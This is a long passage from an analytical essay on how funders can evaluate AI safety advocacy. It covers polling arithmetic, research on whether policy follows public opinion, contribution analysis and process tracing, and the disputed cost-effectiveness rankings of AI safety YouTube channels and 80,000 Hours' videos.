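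Laws raise the same problem. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, observe that a modest law often satisfies politicians that they have dealt with a problem and exhausts the activists who might have pushed for more. A law that only made AI companies publish their safety policies could therefore help bring about outside testing or prevent it. Laws can also unravel over the years, as the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 did after seeming momentous, while airline deregulation survived strong early opposition.

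Advocates can work on a cause for decades with almost no visible results until the political situation changes abruptly. Teles and Schmitt give the example of the slow persuasion and litigation that came before the 2010 repeal of the ban on gay people serving openly in the US military. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview with both men, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, because advocates need to be prepared but chance mostly determines when they succeed.

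Suppose someone watched one of Robert Miles's videos at 17, in 2018, and is now finishing a doctorate in AI safety. A funder who looked for results in 2020 would have found none. A funder who looks today will find a promising researcher, but will struggle to separate the video's effect from eight years of other influences, including ChatGPT. For someone who expects superintelligence within two years, the important decisions will be made before there is evidence of what today's videos achieved.

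### Shared credit, spillovers and opponents

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns that used much the same methods. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, media work, coalitions and grassroots organising, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Supporters of a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions included well-funded environmental groups, large businesses and Al Gore, whose film on climate change had won an Oscar, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference may have been mainly luck. An evaluator who studied only health reform might have recommended the same strategy that failed on climate.

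Even when luck plays no part, credit is hard to divide between groups. Suppose a bill on outside testing of AI needs one more vote in a state senate, and an email campaign wins over one senator while a teachers' union wins over another. The bill would still have passed if either group had done nothing, so neither made a difference on its own, although together they did. If the bill had needed both votes, each group could truthfully say that it would have failed without them, and a funder who added up their claims would count the same law twice.

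Effects also spread from viewers to people who never saw the video. Someone who watches the SciShow episode on AI may argue about it at work, or a reporter may write it up. Supporters of narrative change hope for this, but it biases comparisons between viewers and non-viewers. Suppose researchers show a video to a random half of a town and it moves those viewers by five points. If the viewers then talk to their neighbours and move them by two points, the researchers will find a difference of only three. They could assign whole towns at random instead, but they would need far more people. Teles and Schmitt add that the benefits often go to other organisations. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, trains young advocates who then leave for more prominent employers, which looks like a staffing problem but is partly a success. A fellowship for AI video-makers could work the same way.

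Opponents adapt as well. According to Teles and Schmitt, flooding Congress with phone calls once showed mass support effectively, but became nearly useless when everyone did it. ControlAI's email tool faces the same risk, since the industry's super PACs could easily pay for one of their own. An early victory may also alarm opponents into organising. If those super PACs are partly a response to what campaigners achieved, an evaluation that counts only the achievements will overstate the campaigners' success.

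### The arithmetic of attribution

Many campaigners hope to see their work reflected in national polls. A simple calculation shows why they usually won't. Suppose a video reaches 1 million of the 260 million adults in the United States and raises the share of its viewers who want outside testing by five percentage points. That is a good result, since 50,000 people have changed their minds. But the national share rises by only

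5 × (1 million ÷ 260 million) ≈ 0.02 percentage points.

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, roughly 150 times as large. To detect the change, a pollster would interview one sample before the campaign and another after it. The number of people needed in each wave is approximately

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where p is the share of people who hold the view (here one half) and d is the size of the change, written as a proportion. The figure 1.96 comes from the convention of accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For a shift of 0.02 points, the answer is about 106 million people per wave. The pollster would have to interview two in every five American adults, twice.

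A randomised trial that shows the same video to one group and not to another needs about 1,570 people in each group to detect the full five-point effect on viewers. That effect is 260 times the effect on the country. Because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, the poll needs 67,600 times as many people as the trial.

Even more ambitious campaigns would be hard to detect. If this one reached every adult in the country and moved them all by five points, two polls of 1,000 people would miss the change about four times in ten. Polls of 10,000 would detect the change reliably only if the campaign reached about 100 million adults. Concentrating the campaign would make its effect easier to detect. If all million viewers lived in a state with 5 million adults, opinion there would rise by one point, and 39,000 respondents per wave would be enough. If the million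 viewers were spread across the country and spillovers doubled the national effect, the pollster would still need about 27 million respondents per wave.

Even interviewing every adult wouldn't isolate the campaign's effect, because the results would also reflect everything else that happened between the two waves of polling, including the AI-assisted hacks of 2026 and whatever the companies released. Any of these could easily move opinion by more than 0.02 points, so neither a rise nor a flat line in the polls after a campaign of this size is evidence of whether it worked.

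The trial avoids this problem because both groups are exposed to the same news. But it measures the video's effect on recruited viewers, who may differ from people who would choose it on YouTube, and it usually can't trace that effect as far as a vote in a legislature. Programme records such as viewer-minutes measure the real audience but don't show whether the video changed anyone's mind. An evaluator can estimate how many minds a campaign changed by multiplying the real audience by the effect in the trial, though nobody has observed the result.

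### Does policy follow opinion?

A campaign that did change public opinion nationwide would still need politicians to respond. The best-known evidence that they don't is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and his assistants collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For 1,779 proposals, he and Page compared support among people with middling incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, along with the positions of interest groups, and checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

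When Gilens and Page tested average citizens, the affluent and interest groups separately, each group's support for a policy predicted whether the government adopted it. They then put all three into one statistical model, which estimates how strongly each group's support predicts adoption when the others' positions are held constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

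Gilens (2015) explains in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that average citizens often get the policies they want because the affluent want the same ones. This is discouraging for campaigners, because if the public wins only by coincidence, persuading the public won't change policy unless the affluent also agree. It would also mean that the donors who spent a decade on elite institutions were targeting the right audience.

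One criticism of the finding comes from Bashir (2015), who points out in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the opinions of the two income groups are so similar that it is very hard to tell whose opinion matters. Their correlation is 0.94 before Gilens and Page correct for survey error. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence and reported that the method wrongly put it near zero in more than 20 percent of trials. This simulation is weak evidence because he kept only about one in twenty of the datasets he generated, and his selection favoured those with low estimates. Without that filter and his conversion of the outcomes to yes or no, the share falls below 1 percent.

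Bashir's simpler observations are better supported. When average citizens and the affluent disagreed, each group got its way about as often as the other. The full model explains less than 10 percent of the variation in what the government did. Changes happened 47 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans favoured them, 52 percent when the affluent favoured them as strongly, and 23 percent when neither group favoured them. Overwhelming public support was therefore associated with about double the chance of success, though slightly more than half of these proposals still failed.

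Peter Enns made the most thorough criticism in May 2026. He and Gilens had argued about this in 2015, when Gilens replied that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result came from 5.1 percent of the data, and that giving the middle class the same success rate would have changed only about 20 policies in more than two decades.

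To separate the influence of richer and poorer people, Gilens looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points, and found that support among the poor made no difference to whether a proposal was adopted. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) shows that this method can produce that result even if poor people's support does make a difference. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes when the parts are combined.

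In a hypothetical example, bills fall into two groups: those the affluent like more than the poor do, and those the poor like more. In the first group, 35 percent of bills pass when 20 percent of poor people support them, and 45 percent pass when 40 percent do. In the second group, 30 percent pass at 60 percent support, and 40 percent pass at 80 percent support. In both groups, bills pass more often when more poor people support them. But a straight line fitted through all four points is flat, and a researcher who saw only that line would conclude that the government ignores the poor.

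Enns thinks the data can't show whether all groups have equal influence, so he treats the public as a whole. In this analysis, public support predicts policy at least as strongly as the positions of business groups do (the coefficients are 3.11 and 2.37, a difference that could be due to chance). He also points out that Gilens's affluent group isn't especially rich. Its income in 2022 was just over $155,000, which a family with two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn. None of this research measures the influence of billionaires, so it reveals little about how much influence the donors behind the AI super PACs can buy.

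In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the correction changes the political conclusion. Enns's own results show that a proposal is more likely to become law when the affluent want it more than the poor do, and Gelman thought most people had already taken roughly this from Gilens. Enns doubts that the pattern is an advantage for the affluent, because it also holds for proposals that most affluent people oppose. He suspects that organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves cause the pattern.

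Whether broad public opinion has any influence matters more to campaigners than which income group has the most. Enns has the better case on the first question, because the claim of near-zero influence depended on methods that could not support it. But his positive result is still a correlation, and politicians and the public may both have responded to the same events. The surveys also asked mostly about proposals already under discussion, whereas many AI campaigners are trying to get a proposal discussed at all.

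*In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* lists several conditions for public opinion to become policy, including that politicians know what the public wants, have a strong enough incentive to act on it, and are able to do so. Wiblin's plan to get ordinary people to post their real views about AI is meant to show politicians what the public thinks. A super PAC's money affects their incentives. A state legislature may want to restrain a company based abroad but be unable to.

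### When success removes its own evidence

If politicians do respond, the polls may begin to look worse for the campaign that persuaded them. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, explains why. Survey questions usually ask whether people want more or less of something than they have now. The answer depends on how much they want and on how much they are getting:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the public's preferred level of policy, P is the actual level, and R is the demand for more. When the government raises P, R falls, just as a thermostat stops signaling for heat once the room is warm.

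Wlezien tested this on US federal spending between the 1970s and 1991. For defence and five social programmes, he subtracted the percentage of people who thought the government was spending too much from the percentage who thought it was spending too little. This figure tended to fall when Congress appropriated more money and rise when Congress cut back.

Suppose the strictness of a government's AI regulation is measured from 0 to 100. The public wants 60 and the law is at 30, so demand for more regulation is 30. A campaign then raises the public's preference to 70, and the government responds by moving the law to 55, which reduces demand for more regulation to 15. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the campaign had lost half its support, even though the public now wants stricter regulation than before and the law has become stricter.

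Because of the same mechanism, campaigners can get credit for changes they didn't cause. If a government repeals rules on AI, the demand for regulation may rise even if nobody campaigns for it.

It isn't clear how well the thermostatic model fits AI. Wlezien expected the public to respond only where a policy is clearly defined and people care about it, and AI policy has no equivalent of an annual budget figure. *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (Pacheco, 2013) also found that the effect depends on an issue's salience. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports that people learn which way policy is heading from newspapers and television, so a technical law that gets no coverage might leave public demand unchanged. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue that the model describes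 issues that divide the parties, while opinion on issues that reflect changing social values follows long trends. AI could turn out to be either kind of issue. Pollsters can reduce the confusion by asking about a specific rule, such as compulsory outside testing, in the same words before and after the law changes.

Success is even harder to see when the goal is to prevent harm. If outside testers find a dangerous fault and the company fixes it, the public sees no accident and may decide that the testing was unnecessary.

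### What evaluators do instead

Evaluators can rarely isolate a campaign's effect on a law, so they often try to establish whether the campaign contributed to it. Around 2000, John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, set out a six-step method for this called contribution analysis. Suppose that 11 months after the nonprofit releases its ten-minute video, a state passes the law on outside testing that the nonprofit wanted. The facts below are invented.

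1. The evaluator chooses a question she can answer. She asks whether the video helped persuade a senate committee to keep the testing clause, since "Did we cause the law?" is too broad.
2. She writes down the theory of change and its rivals. Viewers may have sent emails that influenced undecided senators, but the senators may also have responded to a recent hack or a union's lobbying.
3. She gathers the evidence that already exists, such as views within the state, emails by district, committee records and news reports.
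4. She writes a first account of the contribution and looks for its weak points. All nine members of the committee received emails, but six had endorsed the clause before the video appeared.
5. She looks for evidence on those weak points. She interviews staff of the other three senators and asks an opposing lobbyist what changed their minds.
6. She revises the account. Two offices barely remember the emails. The third says they led the senator to request a briefing, and that the hack then settled the matter.

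The nonprofit can now say that it probably helped bring one senator to a briefing. This is a much weaker claim than "our video passed a law", but it is much more useful because it suggests sending future emails only to undecided offices. However, the method can't measure how large the contribution was, and it depends on an evaluator who is willing to disappoint her client.

Process tracing, which evaluators borrowed from political science, gives stricter rules for judging each piece of evidence. Some facts have to be true if a causal claim is right. If the emails changed the senator's vote, for instance, they must have arrived before she made up her mind. Political scientists call this a "hoop test", because the claim has to jump through the hoop to survive. The claim that Robert Williams's arrest led to San Francisco's facial recognition ban fails this test, because the ban came first. A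 "smoking gun" is a fact that would be surprising if the claim were false, such as a memo in which the senator's staff cite the emails as a reason to change her vote.

Failing to find a smoking gun proves little. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20 percent belief that the emails changed the senator's vote. She thinks she would find a smoking-gun memo 30 percent of the time if they had, and 2 percent of the time if they hadn't. Finding the memo should raise her belief to about 79 percent, but failing to find it should lower her belief only to about 15 percent. The starting figures are guesses, but writing them down lets a sceptic dispute them.

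In outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed, the evaluator collects changes in what people or institutions have done, works backwards to ask whether the project contributed to them, and checks the answers with people outside the project. This suits projects that never specified a goal. For CivAI's demonstrations, an evaluator might list every bill, hearing or new security procedure that followed a briefing and ask the officials involved how it came about. But the staff who nominate the changes are likely to remember the good ones, so the evaluation can miss briefings that had no effect or left an official worried about the wrong thing.

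### Judging organisations over projects

Teles and Schmitt doubt that evaluators can learn much about a single project, even with careful methods. They call the evaluation of advocacy a craft that depends on "trained judgment" and suggest that funders mostly stop evaluating particular campaigns. Instead, they want funders to ask whether an organisation reads politics well, finds talented people and changes its tactics when they stop working. They also advise funders to make many different bets and judge the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. Their ideal evaluator resembles an intelligence analyst who knows the people involved, including which of them exaggerate, and combines sources that are all unreliable in different ways.

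A funder who demands that ControlAI stick to a three-year plan may punish it for responding sensibly to an event that nobody foresaw. Teles told Firetail that funders can track metrics such as downloads and retweets, but that these may not lead to any change in policy. A bad strategy can also succeed through luck, so rewarding past success is a poor way to choose whom to fund next.

Evaluators have objected that Teles and Schmitt underrate the alternatives. A reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agrees that advocacy is different but points out that evaluators have methods besides randomised trials, and can help advocates state their assumptions and later check which were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the same journal, gives funders nine conditions to look for in a campaign, such as effective champions and good timing, to supplement expert judgment.

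The more serious weakness is that it is hard to tell whether the judge is any good. Teles and Schmitt admit that competitors may rate one another too harshly and friends too generously, and that all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their own importance. These biases matter especially in AI safety, where people at small organisations often know each other and seek money from the same donors. Teles and Schmitt also make the mistake they warn against when they write that politics has vindicated the conservative foundations that trusted their own judgment of their grantees. If outcomes depend so much on luck, a run of victories is weak evidence of good judgment.

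Even a funder's whole portfolio gives limited evidence of its judgment. Suppose a skilled funder makes 20 grants, each with a 5 percent chance of a major success, and an unskilled one makes 20 with a 2 percent chance each. The skilled funder has a 64 percent chance of at least one major success, and the unskilled one has a 33 percent chance. A funder with a major success may therefore still have poor judgment, and more than a third of skilled funders would have no major success at all. A longer record would help, but people who expect superintelligence soon don't think they have time to build up such a record.

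A funder can at least make its judgments easier to check. Before a vote on AI, the funder's staff could write down what they expect each grantee to achieve, including small things such as which legislators will agree to a meeting, and how confident they are. Checking dozens of these forecasts against what happened would show within a year or two whether the staff understand the politics as well as they think.

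## Measuring reach and cost from programme records

A funder who wants firmer evidence than opinion can start with existing records. YouTube shows creators how many people watched a video and for how long, and the creators know roughly what they spent. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen used these records to produce the ranking that Trazzi criticised, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen works at Manifund, a website through which donors fund small projects, and Abramovitch makes grants there. They followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can change the assumptions.

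### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

The ranking depends on a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. Abramovitch collected views and video lengths from YouTube and assumed people watched 33 percent of each video, unless a creator sent him the real figure. He chose the values of the other three terms himself, and these are the weights that Trazzi borrowed for his own formula.

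- Qa, for the audience, is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence, money or talent. Most values should fall between 1 and 10.
- Qf, for fidelity, covers how important the message is and how well the video gets it across. The average Robert Miles video counts as 1. If an evaluator would trade two minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
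- Qm, for alignment, runs from 1 for the message the evaluator most wants people to hear to −1 for its opposite.

Abramovitch then divides by cost. He includes unpaid work at the salary the creator could have earned elsewhere, and subtracts income from advertising and sponsors.

Suppose 100,000 people click on a ten-minute video and watch 33 percent of it on average, for a total of 330,000 viewer-minutes. With an audience weight of 4 and other weights of 0.5 and 0.8, that comes to 528,000 QAVM, or about 106 per dollar if the video cost $5,000. With an audience weight of 12, which Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers, it would be about 317 per dollar.

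Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar. By comparison, a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs about $8 million and reaches 120 million people, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting existing videos on YouTube costs about as much per minute as the Super Bowl advertisement, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

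These comparisons slightly favour the channels, because their figures of 150 to 300 are weighted for quality and the Super Bowl advertisement's figure of 8 is not. Abramovitch and Chen suggest multiplying the 8 by three because the audience is mostly American, which raises it to 24. In the discussion that followed, Abramovitch used income as a rough guide to audience quality and gave the average American a weight of 7, which would raise the figure to more than 50. The channels would still be ahead, and the advertisement's figure leaves out production costs, but their lead would shrink from about twentyfold or more to somewhere between threefold and sixfold.

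The audience weight, Qa, can outweigh every other term in the formula. As an extreme case, Abramovitch and Chen suggest a value of up to a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president. A funder who used that value would pay more than $3 million for one minute of the president's time before spending anything on YouTube. The choice of Qa therefore depends on the old disagreement about whether to persuade elites or the public, which view counts can't resolve.

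Because of Qm, the unit can't be used to compare campaigns on opposite sides. Abramovitch assigns a Qm of −1 to a video that urges people to accelerate AI as fast as possible, so the video's score gets worse as more people watch it. An evaluator at a company that wanted faster development could use the same formula with the sign reversed. Each evaluator could measure whether their own side was getting attention more cheaply, but they would have to drop Qm to compare their results.

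### Errors in the inputs

Several creators said that Abramovitch had their figures wrong. The largest correction came from Trazzi, about his TikTok clips. Replying to Manifund's version of the ranking, he wrote that it undercounted his viewer-minutes by a factor of ten and put his costs at $24,000, when he had done only $8,000 worth of work under his grant. With his figures, the entry rose from 18 to 389.

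Abramovitch accepted that he had estimated the viewing time but refused to change how he counted costs. Trazzi had been posting for about 13 weeks, nine of them before the grant began, which cost $26,000 at his own rate of $2,000 a week. Abramovitch had counted unpaid time as a cost for every creator, because otherwise anyone could look efficient for a while by not paying themselves. This seems right, since a funder who wants the clips to continue will have to pay for every week. Trazzi went along with the $26,000 and supplied a longer viewing record of 4.15 million minutes, which gives 160 minutes per dollar.

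Trazzi called the figures of 18 and 389 quality-adjusted, but the arithmetic only works if they are plain viewer-minutes, before any quality weights are applied. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall weight of 0.1. Trazzi gave them 1.0, pointing out that most of the viewing came from clips several minutes long and that most of his audience was over 35.

| Figures used for Trazzi's clips | Viewer-minutes per dollar | With Abramovitch's weight | With Trazzi's weight |
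|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| All 13 weeks of viewing and cost | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Better records settled most of the argument about the first column, but data couldn't settle the argument about the weights. Neither man was disinterested, since Trazzi was scoring his own work and Abramovitch had publicly declined to fund it a few weeks earlier because he thought the salary was too high. Abramovitch says he had planned the ranking before Trazzi asked for money and didn't choose the weights to lower Trazzi's rank.

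Other entries in the ranking also changed. It listed the Future of Life Institute's podcast at 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast itself. He also doubted that people watch a third of a podcast, since viewers of his own most popular ones watch about 12 percent. Abramovitch had used public grants to estimate Rational Animations' costs at about $3.5 million, but the channel told him it had spent nearly $4.4 million.

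Miles's entry shows how much these estimates depend on what is counted as part of a project. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, assuming that ten years of work had cost $100,000 a year. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that his channel's total was 46 million minutes. Adding his appearances on Computerphile, a much larger channel, brought his estimate to 144 million. Those figures give about 480 viewer-minutes per dollar, 15 times Abramovitch's estimate. But the $300,000 leaves out the years he worked unpaid and whatever Computerphile spent, so the true figure is probably between the two.

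The audience weights also had a problem. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everybody thought of Miles first. A few said they worked in AI safety partly because of him. Abramovitch took this as a sign that Miles's viewers were unusually valuable, but Trazzi objected that Miles was simply the earliest. Abramovitch met most of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue where Manifund runs events, and at a regular social evening. Asking people already in these circles will turn up viewers who took action and miss those who watched and forgot about it. The answers show that Miles recruited some people, and most channels lack even that evidence, but they don't measure his effect on the average viewer.

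### What a minute is worth

Even with perfect data, the formula gives the hundredth minute someone watches the same weight as the first. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* quotes criticism from Michael Dickens, who suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less. If he is right, the ranking is biased towards long videos. Dickens also ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, six times as many as the runner-up.

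Abramovitch replied that people rarely do anything because of a video shorter than a minute, while a long podcast or a book can change what they do. Another reader asked him to choose between 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction and 4 million watching an hour of in-depth material. The second scores higher on the formula, with 240 million viewer-minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch wasn't sure which he would choose, but he was fairly sure he would prefer 5 or 6 million hour-long views to the 100 million short ones. So he values an hour-long view at at least 17 two-minute views, compared with 30 under the formula.

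The video-maker Drew Spartz proposed advertising rates as a neutral test. Advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos, which suggests that short clips influence people much less. But Spartz's own earnings also fit Dickens's view. He earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a ten-minute one, so a video four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. Spartz attributed the difference to the number of advertisements YouTube shows. Either way, advertisers pay for a chance to sell something, and a video that persuades viewers to buy a product might not persuade them to write to a senator.

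The best answer probably depends on what the video is for. A voter who only needs to know that a bill exists can learn that in a minute, but someone who might retrain as an AI safety researcher needs many hours. One reader of the ranking pointed out that a viewer-minute isn't valuable for its own sake, unlike a year of healthy life, the unit on which the QAVM is loosely modelled. The reader compared a viewer-minute to a mosquito net, which is only worth paying for if it prevents malaria.

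The ranking also reports average cost, but a funder needs to know what the next dollar will buy, as Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge. The two can differ greatly because a few videos get most of the views and failed channels rarely appear in rankings. When Mox pitched a fellowship for new creators, it told potential applicants that AI safety videos yield about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure comes from people who had already found an audience. Someone who has never made a video will probably do much worse at first, and most of the benefit of training new creators would come from the few who eventually succeed.

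Paid promotion makes the average harder to interpret. Trazzi noticed that some podcasts in the ranking bought views, and argued that their scores mostly reflected the price of YouTube advertising. Abramovitch answered that the calculation is still fair because the costs include this spending. He is right about the costs, but people who were shown a video through paid promotion are likely to care less about it than people who chose it, and a single audience weight for the whole channel doesn't account for that difference.

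80,000 Hours (2025), reviewing its work from 2023 to mid-2025, reports that it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsorships of YouTube creators. On average the results met or exceeded its expectations, and for two years a funder looking only at reach would have considered the spending a success. In the second quarter of 2025, however, 80,000 Hours analysed the impact and concluded that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

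### 80,000 Hours' two videos

The fullest public record of what an AI safety video costs is *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, which the same organisation's video team published in December 2025. The first video dramatises the AI 2027 scenario, and the second recounts how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
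| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour, as published | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per hour, recomputed | $0.11 | $0.42 |

The recomputed figures are total cost divided by hours watched, and they show that the published figure for the second video is slightly too low. Staff time is the least certain number, because the team estimated 450 hours for the first video and assumed the same for the second without asking the staff again. Three months earlier, the presenter, Aric Floyd, had told Abramovitch that the first video cost $126,000 in total, which would make it 9 cents per hour watched. These differences matter little if the alternative is a Super Bowl advertisement, which costs about $8 per hour watched.

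The team had expected the first video to get only 15,000 to 50,000 views. If those viewers had watched for as long as the actual viewers did, just over nine minutes each, an hour of viewing would have cost about $20 to $68. A funder deciding whether to pay for a similar video from a new team should weigh that range alongside the 11 cents. The second video also did far better than the original forecast, which is reassuring, but by then the channel had an audience and a reputation.

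A video's cost per hour also depends on when its views are counted. The first video had about 3 million views after a month and 8.9 million by December. The following May, Arden Koehler put it above 10 million in a list of vacancies at 80,000 Hours. YouTube tells advertisers that 40 percent of a video's views come more than a month after release, and for this one it was about two thirds. Extra viewers cost nothing, so the cost per hour keeps falling, and a ranking made on one day will favour older videos.

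In the retrospective, the team also compares the value of an hour of watching with that of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be people the organisation wants to recruit, and they probably pay less attention, but most of them would never have found the website. The team thinks an hour of watching could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. On that estimate, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between $0.34 and $34 for the AI 2027 video, and between $1.25 and $125 for the MechaHitler video.

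According to the retrospective, even the worst case is towards the cheaper end of what the organisation accepts from its other programmes, but it doesn't give that range. The nearest public benchmark comes from Vasco Grilo, a reader who responded to 80,000 Hours' online review. He divided the organisation's total costs by the hours people spent with its content, and got $14.90 for 2022 and $18 for 2024. At $18, the first video would be better value if an hour of watching it were worth at least about 1/160 of an ordinary hour with 80,000 Hours' content. The second would need at least 1/43. Both thresholds fall inside the team's range for the relative value of an hour, so the records don't settle whether the videos were good value. The $18 is also too high for a fair comparison, because it includes the cost of careers advisers and a job board, which aren't meant to fill people's time.

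The first video brought in about 197,000 subscribers and the second about 50,000. Viewers left a like 4 percent of the time on the first and nearly 6 percent on the second, and on average watched 29 percent of the first and 35 percent of the second. To judge these figures, the team asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for typical values, but thought its benchmark for solid performance on a long video, 40 to 50 percent watched, was much too high. A comparison with videos of the same length on similar channels would have been more useful.

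The figures don't measure whether viewers understood the subject. One critic thought the AI 2027 video didn't make clear how heavily the scenario depends on its authors' judgement. Someone who agreed could give it a low Qf, or even a negative Qm, and then its 1.4 million hours would count against it. Some commenters on the second video thought it was too hard on Musk, and others thought it was too soft. The team took this as a sign of balance, which it may be, but YouTube commenters are a small and unusual part of the audience.

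The team acknowledged that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed viewers' behaviour, and that it hadn't decided what it wanted them to do. When a reader from an animal welfare charity asked what the videos were for, the team replied that it had no end metric yet, "so we don't know how much impact we're having". It hoped to settle the question within three to six months.

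### Counting actions

Trazzi thinks evaluators should count what viewers do. His main evidence is the Siliconversations video, which led to 2,000 emails, at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations' collaboration with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, so even if it had produced as many emails, that would be one for every 700 views. If the two videos were equal in length and quality, Rational Animations would be about 18 times ahead in QAVM but behind in emails. Siliconversations wasn't in the original ranking, and *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* argues that it belongs at the top.

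An email is closer to what campaigners want than a viewer-minute is, and it is harder to produce by accident. But the comparison is incomplete because Trazzi doesn't report what either video cost or exactly how many emails the collaboration produced. One person can also write to several politicians, so 2,000 emails may have come from considerably fewer than 2,000 people. The rate would be hard to repeat with a larger audience, since viewers of the AI 2027 video would have had to send politicians more than 220,000 emails to match it.

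Evaluators who count actions still have to weight them. If one video leads to 2,000 emails and another leads one person to spend a career on AI safety, comparing them means deciding how many emails a career is worth. People will disagree about that at least as much as Abramovitch and Trazzi disagreed about TikTok. Creators who are paid per action may also ask for petition signatures rather than enrolments in a 25-hour course, because signatures are much easier to get.

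Evaluators should choose between counting viewing time and counting actions according to how soon a video is supposed to work. Emails are a sensible measure for a video released a week before a vote, because it is meant to get people to write before the vote. They are a poor measure for a film that introduces teenagers to AI. Viewing time at least suggests that somebody was paying attention to the film, but to find out whether it had a lasting effect, the evaluator would have to find some of the viewers a few years later.

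Better tracking would help with both. Trazzi suggests that 80,000 Hours and ControlAI publish how much traffic each video sent to their websites. A creator could give every video its own link, and a course could ask applicants how they heard about it and what they would have done otherwise. This would cost almost nothing compared with $160,000 for a video. Link counts would be too low because they would miss people who closed the video and searched for the course later, but this would affect every channel, so comparisons between channels might still be informative.

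The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about extinction risks, responded to the ranking by multiplying reach by a measured rate of persuasion. In the group's surveys, an average of 22 percent of people changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing one of its articles or videos, and the change lasted. Applying that rate to the readership of the group's press coverage gave an estimate of 1.8 million people persuaded. The method estimates the right outcome, but the founder based most of the readership on newspaper circulation, which includes people who skipped the article, and admitted that the readership might be too high. If only one subscriber in ten read the article, the group persuaded about 180,000 people.

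### Records from 2026

In the spring of 2026, 80,000 Hours was still describing its videos to the public in terms of views. Its *Half-year update* (2026), published in March, reports that the MechaHitler video had passed three million views and that Hank Green had recommended it. According to the retrospective, Green's recommendation had no visible effect on views. In a list of vacancies in May, Koehler added that the video had won a Webby, an award for internet content.

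The same update gives more evidence of the effects of another programme, the 80,000 Hours job board. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about the board and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the best candidates had come through the board. The employers also reported more weak applicants than in 2024. The placement count is much smaller than three million but far more informative, because employers who know the candidates reported what happened to them. It still doesn't show how many would have found the same job another way. 80,000 Hours had earlier made a stricter claim about its headhunting service, reporting that 491 searches had led to 24 known placements in which the search made some difference.

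Falling numbers need to be interpreted as carefully as rising ones. In the second half of 2025, the organisation's website had fewer visits and its newsletter grew more slowly. According to the update, this was mainly because the marketing team was paying for fewer new subscribers. An outsider with only the traffic figures might have concluded that the public was losing interest in AI.

80,000 Hours has also used surveys of people in effective altruism, the movement it came from, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In a 2024 survey, 59 percent said the organisation was important in getting them involved. The survey predates the AI in Context channel, and it has the same flaw as Abramovitch's question about Miles, since it reached only people who had got involved.

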